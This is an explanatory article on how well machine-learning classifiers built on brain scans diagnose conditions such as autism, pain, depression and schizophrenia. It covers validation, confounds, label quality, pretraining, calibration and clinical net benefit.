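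To get a more trustworthy figure, Traut, Heuer and colleagues organised an open contest in 2018, which they reported in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (2022). They gave entrants structural and functional brain measurements from 1,150 people, 549 of whom had autism. They then ran the entrants' code on hidden data from 967 other people, including more than 200 from a Paris hospital. The contest attracted 146 entrants, and 61 teams made 589 submissions.

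Afterwards the organisers combined the ten best models and reported these AUCs:

| Data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden set, all data | 0.80 |
| Hidden set, functional scans only | 0.79 |
| Hidden set, structural scans only | 0.66 |
| New sample from another project, EU-AIMS | 0.72 |

After the contest, the organisers found that 56 people from the Paris hospital were also in ABIDE, and removed them before these analyses to fix the data leak.

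Many entrants overestimated their models' accuracy from the public data. Models with a cross-validated AUC above 0.8 on that data scored lower on the hidden set, while models that had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 generally kept their scores. Deep networks overfitted badly. Most of the ten winning entries used logistic regression or linear support vector machines.

The organisers had given everyone a starting program, a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. Replacing its map of 39 brain regions with one of 249 raised its AUC from 0.716 to 0.790. The best of the hundreds of submissions reached 0.799, less than 0.01 above this simple model with the finer map.

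The fall from 0.80 to 0.72 in the EU-AIMS sample, which had 360 people with autism and 268 controls, is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Traut and colleagues suspected that differences in IQ caused it, because the new participants had lower average scores.

Age and sex may also have contributed. In the hidden set, the people with autism were 14.6 years old on average and the controls were 20.6. In the new sample, the averages were 16.6 and 17.0. Females made up 12% of the people with autism and 32% of the controls in the hidden set, compared with 27% and 35% in the new sample. Predicting autism from sex alone would give an AUC of 0.60 in the hidden set and 0.54 in the new sample.

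However, the groups had similar ages in the public data, so the models could not have learned from those data that older people are usually healthy. Adding age and sex to the scans also raised the AUC only from 0.79 to 0.80, but this is a weak test because the scans already contain much of the information about age and sex.

In the contest, the region around the precuneus, towards the back of the brain on its inner surface, seemed the most important. But accuracy stayed high after the organisers deleted up to half of the regions, starting with the most important, and retrained the models. As in Adkinson and colleagues' experiments, a region could be predictive without being necessary.

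### Three levels of evidence

Because no single test is enough, Kohoutová and colleagues recommend judging a classifier at three levels:

| Level | What researchers want to know | Some of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the whole model works, for whom, and whether a confound explains it | Sensitivity and specificity, data from new sites, a model trained on confounds alone |
| Features | Which measurements it depends on | Bootstrap tests, virtual lesions |
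| Biology | Whether those measurements make sense given other evidence | Earlier studies, drugs, brain stimulation, animal experiments |

In a bootstrap test, researchers build a new sample of the original size by drawing people at random from their sample, putting each one back before the next draw. They train the model again on the new sample, repeat both steps perhaps 10,000 times, and keep the features whose weights are reliably above or below zero. The test measures only how stable the weights are, so it cannot rule out suppressors.

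In a virtual lesion, researchers remove a brain network from the model and measure how much accuracy falls. Jiang, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Brain Biomarkers*, compared this with testing each network alone, using a model that predicted working memory. Removing the ventral attention and frontoparietal networks reduced accuracy most, while the ventral attention and default mode networks predicted best alone. They advise comparing each network with random sets of features of the same size, because a large network may matter only because it has more features.

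Feature tests sometimes reveal an obvious fault. If the most important voxels lie in the fluid-filled ventricles, for example, Kohoutová and colleagues would rebuild the model.

It is harder to check a model strictly against biology. Kohoutová and colleagues count agreement with earlier research in a model's favour, but they also say that a model that contradicts it may lead to a discovery. Both views are reasonable, but together they mean that researchers can hardly ever reject a model by comparing it with the literature. Experiments that intervene in the brain are a better test because a model can fail them. Kohoutová and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained a model on electrical recordings from mice to detect vulnerability to depression. The researchers then made mice vulnerable in other ways, including by changing gene activity, and found that the model responded.

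Few studies go this far. Jiang and colleagues reviewed 326 studies that predicted traits or clinical outcomes from brain scans and concluded that researchers often treat accuracy as the gold standard even when they want to learn about the brain.

### The framework applied to pain

The neurologic pain signature is one of the most thoroughly tested patterns in neuroimaging. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, built it from functional scans of 20 healthy volunteers. They heated each volunteer's forearm to four levels, from harmless warmth to strong pain, 12 times per level, and asked for ratings. They then trained a penalised linear model to predict the ratings, using only brain areas that a database of earlier studies suggested were relevant. The model gives each voxel a weight, and applying the weights to a new scan produces one number,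 the predicted pain.

The signature as a whole separated painful from harmless heat with 93% sensitivity and specificity in 33 new volunteers on a different scanner. Wager and colleagues did not retrain it, although they reset the cut-off for the new scanner. They also reported that the heat did not make volunteers move their heads and that head movement did not predict pain.

They then tested whether the signature responds to distress in general. Forty people who had recently gone through a painful break-up looked at photographs of their former partner and of a friend. The signature did not reliably distinguish the two (56% correct, where guessing gives 50%), but in 95% of people it was stronger for painful heat than for the former partner's photograph.

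Spisak and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis, *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (2018), in which the signature had an effect size of 2.3 standard deviations across more than 600 participants from 20 studies. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* reports that the signature also detected pain or discomfort in the stomach, rectum or oesophagus in 87% to 100% of people, in four studies of 15 to 30 people each.

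The neurologic pain signature can also respond to tasks that weren't meant to hurt. In *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature against breathlessness*, Harrison, Hayen and colleagues (2021) scanned 40 people who breathed against resistance, waited for the resistance to begin, or tapped their thumb against their fingers. The signature responded to all three, most strongly to the tapping. The responses to breathlessness and to waiting for it appeared again in a second group of 19.

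By then, researchers had tried the signature on more than 40 groups of people. It had passed many tests of specificity, but most had compared pain with emotional or mental challenges. Harrison and colleagues' results show that a response above zero is not proof of pain. The study did not include a painful condition, so it doesn't show whether tapping produces as strong a response as pain does.

At the feature level, the bootstrap test picked out areas that process signals from the body, such as the thalamus, the insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex. Harrison and colleagues found that a small part of the insula, at the top and back, did not respond positively to breathlessness or tapping. A future version of the classifier might label a scan as showing pain only if that part responds.

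The signature's overlap with areas known from pain research is weak biological evidence, because Wager and colleagues chose the areas in advance from earlier studies. Their drug experiment is more convincing. They gave 21 volunteers remifentanil, an opioid painkiller, sometimes without telling them, and the signature's response to painful heat fell substantially.

Placebos, by contrast, lower reported pain but usually have little effect on the signature, as Harrison and colleagues note in reviewing earlier studies. The signature seems to track the brain's processing of signals from the body and to miss some of what shapes the experience of pain. The weight map alone could not have supported this conclusion, which required evidence from all three levels.

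### Why pain is easier to learn than depression

The signature needed only 20 people, while classifiers for depression do poorly with nearly 2,000. One reason is that each volunteer in a pain study is scanned both in pain and not in pain. Suppose activity in a region varies between people with a standard deviation of 3 units, pain adds 2 units in everyone, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 units. A researcher compares a scan taken during pain with one taken without pain, and guesses that the scan with higher activity is the pain scan. The guess is right about 68% of the time if the scans come from different people, but more than 99% of the time if they come from the same person, because the differences between people cancel out.

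The same effect appears in Wager and colleagues' data. When they compared two scans from the same person, the signature distinguished painful heat from the distress of a break-up 95% of the time. With one cut-off for everybody, it still detected 85% of the painful heat scans, but misclassified 27% of the break-up scans as painful.

Researchers can also repeat a painful stimulus many times and average the scans. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* reports that two pain signatures together explained 25.7% of the variation in pain ratings from single trials, and 89.4% after averaging over 25 trials. Repeating a scan of someone with depression reduces measurement error, but not the differences between that person and other people.

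Experiments on states also avoid most confounds. The volunteer has the same age, sex, medication and scanner in both conditions, and the researcher randomizes when the heat comes on. Movement can still be a confound, because people may flinch. Researchers cannot switch depression on and off in this way.

As a rule of thumb, Kohoutová and colleagues recommend more than 50 participants with one to two hours of scanning each for predicting changes within people, though studies often use just over 20 participants. For predicting differences between people, they recommend more than 300.

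A brain pattern that measures a mental state well may not work as a test for an illness. *Affective neural signatures do not distinguish women with emotion dysregulation* pooled three studies of signatures that track momentary negative emotion. The signatures did not separate women who have difficulty regulating their emotions from healthy women, although the first group might be expected to respond more strongly to unpleasant pictures. The signatures' internal consistency was only 0.48 to 0.72 (1 would be perfect), so noise may have hidden a small difference.

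### How good are the labels?

Even with no confounds, a classifier can only learn the diagnoses it is trained on. Easley and colleagues tested how well standard methods identify 17 groups of diagnoses in UK Biobank, defined by codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), the system that hospitals use to record illnesses. The groups covered mental disorders and diseases of the nervous system. Each had between 125 and 1,329 patients, and each patient had a matched control. The team trained random forests on 100 random splits of each group.

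Using structural scans, classifiers could distinguish only demyelinating diseases, such as multiple sclerosis, from health significantly better than chance, with an accuracy of 68%. That result held when the researchers left out whole sites. When they added 17 sets of features from functional scans and one set of social and demographic data, and corrected for the extra tests, only depression remained significant. Its best accuracy, 58%, came from the social and demographic data, so personal information did better than scans, as it had in the ADHD competition.

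The same methods separated the oldest participants (aged 67 to 70) from the youngest (aged 40 to 42) with 90% accuracy in about 250 people and 94% in about 2,700. Easley and colleagues took this as evidence that the scans and algorithms work and that ICD-10 diagnoses are unreliable targets. However, such a large age gap makes the groups easier to separate. Separating groups only a few years apart would be a fairer comparison with detecting a mild or past illness.

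Their significance test was also strict because it compared the average accuracy with the spread of scores across individual test sets, which is wide when the test sets are small. A group of 250 people leaves 50 for each test, so accuracy had to reach about 62% to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. The results therefore rule out large differences for most diagnoses, but not small ones.

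Software also translated the labels from hospital and family doctors' records, and Easley and colleagues acknowledge that this translation is imprecise. Labelling errors lower a classifier's measured accuracy. If 15% of the labels in each group are wrong, a classifier that recognises the true condition 75% of the time will agree with the labels in only 67.5% of cases (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15), and a perfect one will appear 85% accurate.

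Better records would help, but probably not enough. Flint and colleagues' patients came from research studies of depression, where diagnosis is more careful than in routine records, but the classifier was only 61% accurate.

### When one diagnosis covers several conditions

Even a correctly recorded diagnosis can be a poor target for a classifier. Psychiatrists diagnose depression from a list of symptoms, and a patient needs only some of them, so two people with the same diagnosis may share few symptoms. One condition can also be diagnosed under several names. In UK Biobank, 39% of the people with an anxiety diagnosis also had one for depression.

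Yamashita and colleagues found connections that differed between people with depression and controls by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. Every patient might differ by about that much, or a third of the patients might differ by 1.2 standard deviations and the rest not at all. Both cases would produce the same average and the same activation pattern, but in the second case the pattern would describe only a minority of patients.

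If half the patients had an unusually strong connection and the other half an unusually weak one, the average difference between patients and controls would be zero. A linear classifier would give the connection no weight, and its map would be blank there. A nonlinear model could in principle learn that patients lie at the two extremes, but in the imagined study it would have only 20 patients of each kind.

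Mixed diagnoses also make failures of external validation hard to interpret. Suppose the third of patients with the large difference have a distinct condition. If half the patients at a specialist clinic have it, the average difference there is 0.6 standard deviations. If a tenth of a family doctor's patients have it, the average is 0.12. A classifier trained at the clinic would seem to fail at the family doctor's, even though it had found a real sign of the condition. A classifier that relied on a confound present only at the clinic would fail in the same way.

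Traut and colleagues doubt that variety among patients is the main obstacle to classifying autism. Their predictions improved steadily as they added sites with different recruitment policies, and they conclude that sample size matters more. But they also estimate that 10,000 participants would raise the AUC only to 0.83, about the most that comparing patients with controls could achieve. A limit that low would be expected if the diagnosis covers several conditions, although noisy scans could also cause it. For further progress, they suggest measuring how strongly each person shows autistic traits instead of sorting people into two groups.

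Comparing healthy people with patients who have one diagnosis also can't show that a pattern is specific to that diagnosis. Easley and colleagues trained one model to sort 1,062 people into the 17 diagnostic groups or a healthy group, with 59 people in each. It classified 85 people correctly, compared with the 59 expected from guessing. A classifier that separates depressed from healthy people may therefore be detecting something common to many illnesses, such as poor sleep or inactivity. To find out, the imagined team would have to check how many people with anxiety, chronic pain or schizophrenia its classifier labels as depressed.

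## Can knowledge from outside the sample improve both accuracy and interpretability?

Scans from eighty people provide very little information about thousands of features. To learn more, a team has to add knowledge from outside the sample, such as anatomy, physiology or other people's scans. An ordinary penalty on a model's weights already does this crudely by adding the assumption that most effects are small.

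More specific knowledge can help more, but it can also do more harm. Suppose the team estimates the effect of one connection with a standard error of 0.11, and a large earlier study measured the same effect with a standard error of 0.05. The best way to combine them is to weight each by one over its squared standard error, which gives the earlier study 83% of the weight and a combined standard error of 0.046. To match that with its own data alone, the team would have to recruit about 470 people. But if the earlier study's value is off by 0.2 for the new patients, the combined estimate will be off by about 0.17, which is more than the team's own typical error.

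The form of the outside knowledge affects whether people can still interpret the model. The ratio of two brain volumes has a meaning before training starts, but the internal features of a network pretrained on 50,000 scans do not.

### Anatomical ratios

Deep brain stimulation treats movement disorders with electrodes implanted in the brain. Some patients' thinking may decline afterwards, so hospitals test it before surgery. *A Reproducible Framework for Bias-Resistant Machine Learning on Small-Sample Neuroimaging Data* (Dwarampudi, Purks and colleagues, 2026) used structural scans of 332 patients at the University of Florida to predict whether their risk of cognitive decline had been rated low or elevated. Clinicians gave these ratings before surgery, although the paper describes the task as predicting a cognitive outcome. A perfect classifier would therefore reproduce the clinicians' ratings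 without showing who declined.

Software measured the volumes of 109 regions in each scan, and the team turned them into features with a known meaning, including each region's share of the volume inside the skull, the ratio of the ventricles to the brain, the ratio of grey to white matter, and differences between the left and right sides. A person with 30 ml of ventricle in a 1,200 ml skull and one with 40 ml in a 1,600 ml skull both have a ventricle share of 2.5%. Dividing by skull volume removes head size before training, so there is less need for a linear model to cancel it by giving a large weight to an unaffected region.

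The team tested 13 kinds of model with nested cross-validation and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for random guessing.

| Model | Original volumes | Engineered features |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| Logistic regression | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 55.6% | 61.9% |

The random forest had the best score but gained only 0.4 points from the new features, or about one person in 332. The two linear models gained about six points each. That makes sense because a linear model can't calculate a ratio, while a forest can approximate one by splitting several times on two volumes. However, six points is only slightly more than the margin of error for 332 people, and the two linear models are too similar to count as independent evidence.

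Dwarampudi and colleagues credit a compact subset of features in their abstract, but report in their methods that they kept all of them. They also present the nested design as a way to correct optimistic scores, but ordinary cross-validation gave lower scores, of 57% to 59%, when optimism would have raised them. The nested procedure probably scored better because it also tuned the cut-off for calling a patient high-risk. Nobody has yet tested the classifier at another hospital.

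Dividing a region's volume by head size corrects for head size only if the region grows in proportion to the head. If ventricles are disproportionately large in big heads, people with big heads will seem to have lost brain tissue. A team can check this by plotting the ratio against head size in healthy people. If the ratios discard useful information, models that use the original volumes will do better.

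### A model of how brain regions drive one another

Generative embedding uses existing knowledge about how the brain produces the signal in a scan. Brodersen and colleagues introduced the fMRI version in *Generative Embedding for Model-Based Classification of fMRI Data* (2011). They scanned 11 people with moderate aphasia (a language impairment) after a stroke and 26 healthy people while they all listened to speech.

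The method starts with a small model of the regions involved, in this case three on each side of the brain that carry and process sound. In its simplest form, the model is

dx/dt = Ax + Cu

Here x is the activity in each region and u is the input, such as speech. A holds how strongly each region drives the others, and C holds how strongly the input drives each region. A second set of equations turns this activity into the slow blood signal that the scanner records. Software then adjusts the strengths for each person until the predicted signal matches the recorded one, while keeping them within a plausible range. This fitting method is called dynamic causal modelling.

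Each person's scan thus becomes a short row of connection strengths, and a linear support vector machine classifies the rows. Six regions have 15 correlations between them but up to 30 directed connections. A correlation doesn't show whether region 1 drives region 2 or the reverse, but A has a separate number for each direction. A weight on one of these numbers therefore refers to the influence of one region on another.

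Brodersen and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of 98%, which corresponds to classifying every patient correctly and misclassifying one control. This was significantly better than methods that used activity or correlations. However, with 11 patients, classifying all of them correctly is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 72%.

Later studies found smaller advantages. In 2014 Brodersen and colleagues applied the method to 41 people with schizophrenia and 42 controls doing a working memory task. It was 78% accurate, compared with 62% for functional connectivity between the same regions. Frässle and colleagues (2020) used scans from 85 people with depression who were followed for two years. Their balanced accuracy was 79% for separating those who stayed ill from those who recovered quickly, but only 61% for separating gradual from quick recovery.

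The largest test, by Galioulline and colleagues (2023), had the weakest result. They used resting scans of 906 UK Biobank participants who had never been depressed to predict who would show signs of depression within three years. On about 180 held-out participants, generative embedding was 62% accurate and functional connectivity was 59% accurate, a gap that chance could easily produce. Predicting a future illness is also much harder than recognising aphasia, so sample size may not explain the whole decline.

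The method assumes that the researchers have chosen the right regions and possible connections between them. If they leave out a region that drives two others, the fitted model may include a false connection to account for the similarity between their signals. Warning signs include a predicted signal that fits the recording poorly, a different set of connections that fits better, and connection strengths that change when the same person has a second scan.

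### Networks small enough to read

In *xEEGNet*, Zanola, Tshimanga and colleagues (2025) built outside knowledge into the structure of a neural network. Doctors know that Alzheimer's disease strengthens the slow theta waves in an EEG and weakens the faster alpha waves. The team wanted a network that would measure such rhythms in a way people could follow.

They used recordings from 88 people: 36 with Alzheimer's, 23 with frontotemporal dementia (a different degenerative disease) and 29 healthy controls. Each recording lasted about 13 minutes, and they cut it into four-second pieces, roughly 200 per person. There are still only 88 people to learn from.

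The team began with ShallowNet, an existing network with some 34,000 parameters, and worked out what each step calculates:

- 40 filters slide along the signal from each of the 19 electrodes, and each lets some frequencies through more than others.
- 40 sets of weights combine the electrodes, which determines where on the scalp the network is measuring.
- The network squares the result and averages it over 0.6 seconds, which gives the power of the rhythm.
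- It takes the logarithm of the power, and a final layer turns these values into a diagnosis.

Zanola and colleagues found that the filters in the first step barely changed from their random starting values during training, in both the best and the worst of the 50 runs. The filters looked as if they picked out particular rhythms, but those patterns came mostly from the random starting values, so pictures of them would not show rhythms learned from dementia patients.

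The team then simplified the network step by step to 168 parameters. Its median performance was only 1.5% lower than ShallowNet's, and it varied less between training runs. The smaller network did learn to select particular frequency bands, each with its own scalp map, and used the bands doctors would expect.

It is less impressive as a classifier. Its median accuracy on the three-way diagnosis was 53.7%, compared with about 33% for random guessing, and results ranged from 34.4% to 74.5%. Each run tested the network on only about nine people, so chance alone could produce a range that wide. Zanola and colleagues also traced the variation mainly to who was in the test set.

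Much larger networks have not clearly done better on these data. DICE-net, with 170.5 million parameters, was 83.3% accurate at distinguishing people with Alzheimer's from healthy people, compared with 79.7% for ShallowNet. That is a difference of about two people out of 65, and the two teams used different kinds of cross-validation.

A network like this detects illness only through the strength of rhythms, so it would miss an illness that changed only their timing between regions. If that timing mattered, larger networks would consistently be more accurate. Finding the expected rhythms in the network doesn't rule out a confound, because drowsiness also weakens alpha waves and strengthens theta waves, and patients may be more likely than controls to doze off during 13 minutes with their eyes closed.

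### Borrowing from other traits

Large studies rarely include the illness a small team wants to predict, but they measure many other things that may be related to it. Meta-matching uses these relationships. In *Multilayer meta-matching*, Chen, An and colleagues (2024) trained models on five studies with between 862 and 36,834 participants. On the largest, UK Biobank, they trained both a deep network and a set of ridge models to predict 67 traits from 87,571 brain connections. The smaller studies added other traits, including cognitive scores and questionnaire answers.

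To use meta-matching, a team runs all these models on its own participants' scans, which replaces each person's 87,571 connections with 458 predicted traits. The team then trains a kernel ridge model on these predictions, using its own labels.

Chen, An and colleagues tested this on healthy young adults and healthy older adults from two Human Connectome Project studies. They trained on between 10 and 200 people, tested on everyone else and repeated this 100 times. This is how often meta-matching predicted a measure better than kernel ridge regression trained directly on the connections:

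| People used for training | Young adults (35 measures) | Older adults (45 measures) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 39 |
| 20 | 30 | 39 |
| 50 | 31 | 40 |
| 100 | 32 | 40 |
| 200 | 34 | 40 |

These counts include improvements of any size. Averaged over all the measures, even a simpler version of meta-matching that learned only from UK Biobank significantly outperformed kernel ridge with more than 10 people. In the three smallest source studies, though, average correlations between predicted and actual scores were only between 0.10 and 0.20, with or without meta-matching.

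The researchers also tried ordinary transfer learning, in which they retrained the last two layers of the UK Biobank network on the small sample. With fewer than 50 people, this did worse than kernel ridge regression, which used no outside data. The two layers probably had too many parameters to fit with so few people, whereas meta-matching leaves the large models unchanged.

Pretraining could distort the interpretation, because a model built on UK Biobank might highlight connections that matter for UK Biobank's traits rather than the new one. To test this, the team trained a kernel ridge model on each full target study (1,019 and 656 people) and used its Haufe-transformed pattern as a stand-in for the true pattern. Among models trained on only 100 people, meta-matching's patterns were as close to the stand-in as those of kernel ridge regression, and transfer learning's were the furthest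 away.

Meta-matching therefore improved accuracy but made the map neither better nor worse. The test probably favoured kernel ridge, because the stand-in was also a kernel ridge model. All the patterns may also share errors, since a penalty smooths them in similar ways.

The final model is only partly interpretable. A clinician could see that it relies on, say, a predicted memory score, but that score comes from models with weights on tens of thousands of connections. If a source trait is related to age and the patients are older than the controls, meta-matching could also make it easier for the classifier to separate the two groups by age.

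The method works only if the new measure is related to something measured in the source studies. Otherwise it should do no better than kernel ridge regression on the same people, which is easy to check. The participants were mostly healthy, so the gains may not carry over to predicting a diagnosis.

### Pretraining on unlabelled scans

BrainIAC uses outside knowledge in a form that is harder to interpret. According to Harvard Gazette's *New AI tool predicts brain age, dementia risk, cancer survival* (2026), Mass General Brigham investigators trained this foundation model on nearly 49,000 brain scans and found that it was especially efficient when training data were limited. *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?* (2026) describes BrainIAC's pretraining as contrastive, meaning the network learns to give similar features to altered copies of the same scan and different features to different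 scans.

In the most extreme tests, BrainIAC's developers adapted it with a single labelled example of each class. The Brighter Side of News' *Brain MRIs and AI predict brain age, cancer survival, and other diseases* reports an AUC of 0.64 for recognising tumours with an IDH gene mutation, which is remarkable for two labelled patients but far too low for a diagnosis. The model's balanced accuracy for identifying the type of scan was 53%. With all the training data, it distinguished mild cognitive impairment from health with an AUC of 0.88.

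Other pretrained models show the same tendency. *BrainDINO* had its largest gains when labels were scarce. In the 2025 competition, Munk and colleagues found that the best models pretrained on outside data beat specialist models trained on the same kind of hospital data as the test cases.

*A foundation model for generalized brain MRI analysis* (2024), the BrainIAC preprint, compares BrainIAC with models trained only on each task's data and with other pretrained models. A small team would also want to know whether it beats a linear model that uses named regional measurements. Yu and colleagues found no clear advantage for their own pretrained transformers over such a model. If BrainIAC doesn't beat the linear model, its features add little to standard measurements, and the team loses interpretability without gaining accuracy.

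### Hospital archives and rare conditions

In *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan pretrained NeuroVFM without labels on 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes from a whole hospital system's archive, then added a small classifier for each of 156 diagnoses. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of patients who had the condition, over at least four orders of magnitude. Going from 10 labelled patients to 100 therefore helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Classifiers for rare conditions are still at a disadvantage after pretraining, but they gain the most from each additional patient.

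Their colleagues' newer model, Neuro-VL, answers questions about scans in ordinary language. Zhao, Rao and colleagues trained it on about 910,000 examinations paired with radiologists' reports (*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, 2026). It beat GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model from March 2026, on 16 of 17 combinations of task and data source.

Zhao and colleagues do not report a separate score for rare conditions. The closest evidence is from children's scans, where Neuro-VL was 89.2% accurate and GPT-5.4 was 61.8%. Their results for single diseases are mixed. For vestibular schwannoma, an uncommon benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance, Neuro-VL was right in 246 of 271 cases in one collection, compared with 215 for GPT-5.4. In a second collection, the scores were nearly equal, at 138 and 135 of 143. For multiple sclerosis, GPT-5.4 did better, with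 42 of 44 correct compared with 37 for Neuro-VL.

Neuro-VL also explains its answers. Before answering, it lists the scans it received, describes what they show and reasons towards a conclusion. Early versions sometimes described types of scan they had not been given, and Zhao and colleagues reduced this by training the model to list its scans first. They caution that the written reasoning and attention maps make the model's answers easier to inspect but do not establish how it reached them.

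They did test whether the answers depended on the scans, by naming the wrong diagnosis for a tumour or a stroke in the question. Neuro-VL still interpreted the scan correctly 90.2% of the time, down from 95.1% when the question named the right diagnosis. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 44.5%.

These results provide little evidence about psychiatric classifiers. The training data included no functional scans, and the model learned from radiologists' reports. Depression has no sign that a radiologist can see on a scan, so the reports would have contained little information about it. All the evaluations also used past examinations, and the researchers plan to test the model on new patients.

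### Longer scans instead of more people

A team can also collect more information from each participant, which leaves the model as readable as before. Ooi and colleagues worked out how far scan time can replace people when predicting traits from functional connectivity. The error has one part that shrinks with the number of people, N, and another that shrinks with N multiplied by the scan time, T:

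error = a / N + b / (N × T)

Doubling the scan time halves only the second part, while doubling the number of people halves both. For scans of up to about 20 minutes, scan time and number of people are nearly interchangeable. After that, adding people helps more.

In one example, models trained on 200 people with 14-minute scans predicted overall cognition with a correlation of 0.33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised this to 0.45, while scanning the original 200 for 58 minutes raised it to 0.40. At Ooi and colleagues' lower prices ($500 an hour plus $500 per person), the original study would cost about $123,000. The longer scans would add $73,000, and the extra people would add $308,000.

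On average, 30-minute scans cost 22% less than 10-minute ones for the same accuracy. Ooi and colleagues recommend scanning for at least 30 minutes, because scanning for too long wastes less money than stopping too early. The advantage of longer scans grows when participants are expensive to recruit, as with a rare illness. But a longer scan only reduces the noise in each person's measurements. If the 40 patients in the imagined study are unusual, scanning them for an hour will measure them more precisely but won't make them more representative.

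## What do clinicians need before they act on a classifier's answer?

Even when a classifier has passed every test for chance, leakage and confounds, a psychiatrist needs to know how likely its answer is to be right for a given patient. That likelihood depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how common the illness is among the people it is used on.

Di Camillo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic resonance imaging–based machine learning classification of schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, pooled 119 studies with 12,723 patients and 13,196 healthy controls. On average, the classifiers had a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 80.0%. If both are 80% and 1,000 people take the test, the results look like this:

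| Share who are ill | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 31% | 97% |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 7.5% | 99.5% |

The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. It matches the accuracy in the top row because half the people there are ill, as in most research studies. The negative results in the bottom row look excellent partly because 98% of the people in that row are healthy.

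A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). With sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a positive result raises a 10% chance of illness (odds of 1 to 9) to 31% (odds of 4 to 9). If a depression classifier got 61% of both patients and controls right, in line with Flint and colleagues' overall accuracy, the multiplier would be only 1.6, and a positive result would raise a 10% chance of depression to 15%.

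Even the 80% figure is probably higher than a clinic would see. Di Camillo and colleagues took the best model from each study, and their data showed signs of publication bias. The classifiers also did better in studies whose patients had more severe symptoms, but doctors most need help with mild or early cases.

Using healthy controls is a bigger problem, because people who see a psychiatrist about possible schizophrenia are rarely healthy. Some have bipolar disorder, depression or a drug problem. Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients have schizophrenia and the classifier correctly flags 80% of them. If it also flags 40% of the other patients instead of 20%, its positive predictive value falls from 63% to 46%.

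### Calibration

Many classifiers give a probability instead of a yes or no. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual rates of illness, so that about 30 of every 100 people given a 30% chance of illness turn out to be ill.

Classifiers trained on equal numbers of patients and controls are badly calibrated for most clinics. If such a model gives someone an 80% chance of illness, that figure assumes that half of the people tested are ill. In a clinic where a tenth are ill, the correct figure is 31%. A team can make this correction if it knows how common the illness is in that clinic.

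Overfitting causes another error, which is harder to correct. In logistic regression, the total s determines the probability. Suppose a model trained on a small sample has weights twice as large as they should be, so every total is doubled. Someone whose real chance of illness is 81% gets 95%, and someone whose real chance is 19% gets 5%. The model still ranks everyone in the same order, so its AUC doesn't change, and neither does its accuracy with a 50% cut-off. A doctor who trusted these probabilities would be far too confident, and couldn't detect the problem from the AUC or accuracy.

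To check calibration, researchers can group people by predicted probability and count how many in each group are ill. The imagined study's 80 people could be split into ten groups of eight. Even if half the people with a given score are ill in the long run, a group of eight could easily include two ill people or six. Small studies can therefore detect only severe miscalibration.

Morgado cites a systematic review of 555 neuroimaging models for psychiatric diagnosis, which found that researchers had not assessed the calibration of any of them. The reviewers rated 83% of the models at high risk of bias and judged none ready for clinical practice.

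### Net benefit

A calibrated probability still doesn't tell a doctor whether using the classifier does more good than harm. Morgado recommends that researchers also calculate net benefit, which weighs the patients a classifier finds against the healthy people it wrongly flags:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of ill and healthy people flagged, and n is the number tested. The threshold t is the lowest chance of illness at which the doctor would act. A doctor who would offer a long interview to anyone with at least a 10% chance of illness accepts up to nine unnecessary interviews for each useful one, so a false alarm counts a ninth as much as a patient found. A doctor who would start a drug with serious side effects only when the chance of illness is at least 50% gives a false alarm and a patient found equal weight.

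With 1,000 people, a tenth of them ill, and the 80% classifier, the net benefit in patients per 1,000 is:

| Threshold for acting | Follow the classifier | Act on everybody | Act on nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76 | 82 | 0 |
| 10% | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −100 | −800 | 0 |

Following the classifier is the best option only if the chance of illness needed to justify the action is between about 3%, the chance after a negative result, and 31%, the chance after a positive one. If the action is so harmless that a 2% chance justifies it, the doctor should offer it to everybody. If it requires a 50% chance, following the classifier does more harm than offering the action to nobody.

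The formula leaves out the price of the scan. It also compares the classifier only with treating everybody or nobody, although a clinic could interview patients to decide whom to treat. Most psychiatric classifiers are trained on labels that come from interviews, so a scan is unlikely to improve on a careful interview. A scan could help when the interview leaves the doctor unsure, or when the doctor needs a prediction, such as whether a patient will respond to a drug. Few studies test classifiers in these cases.

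### The argument over explanations

Ciobanu-Caraus, Aicher and colleagues (2024) argue in *A critical moment in machine learning in medicine* that good performance is not enough. Clinicians must also understand how a model reaches its decisions, so that doctors can make informed treatment choices and patients can give informed consent. They also note that the law leaves it unclear who is responsible when a model's mistake harms someone. They advise researchers to start by asking whether they need a complex model.

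Morgado makes a similar point about psychiatry, where a model may flag a suicide risk that the clinician cannot question. Martin, Townend and colleagues (2023) add a legal reason in *Interpretable machine learning for dementia*. They say that European data protection law has given people a "right to explanation" since 2018, though some lawyers dispute that reading.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often has better evidence that something works than evidence of why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London argued that doctors should judge a diagnostic model by its tested accuracy in the setting where they will use it.

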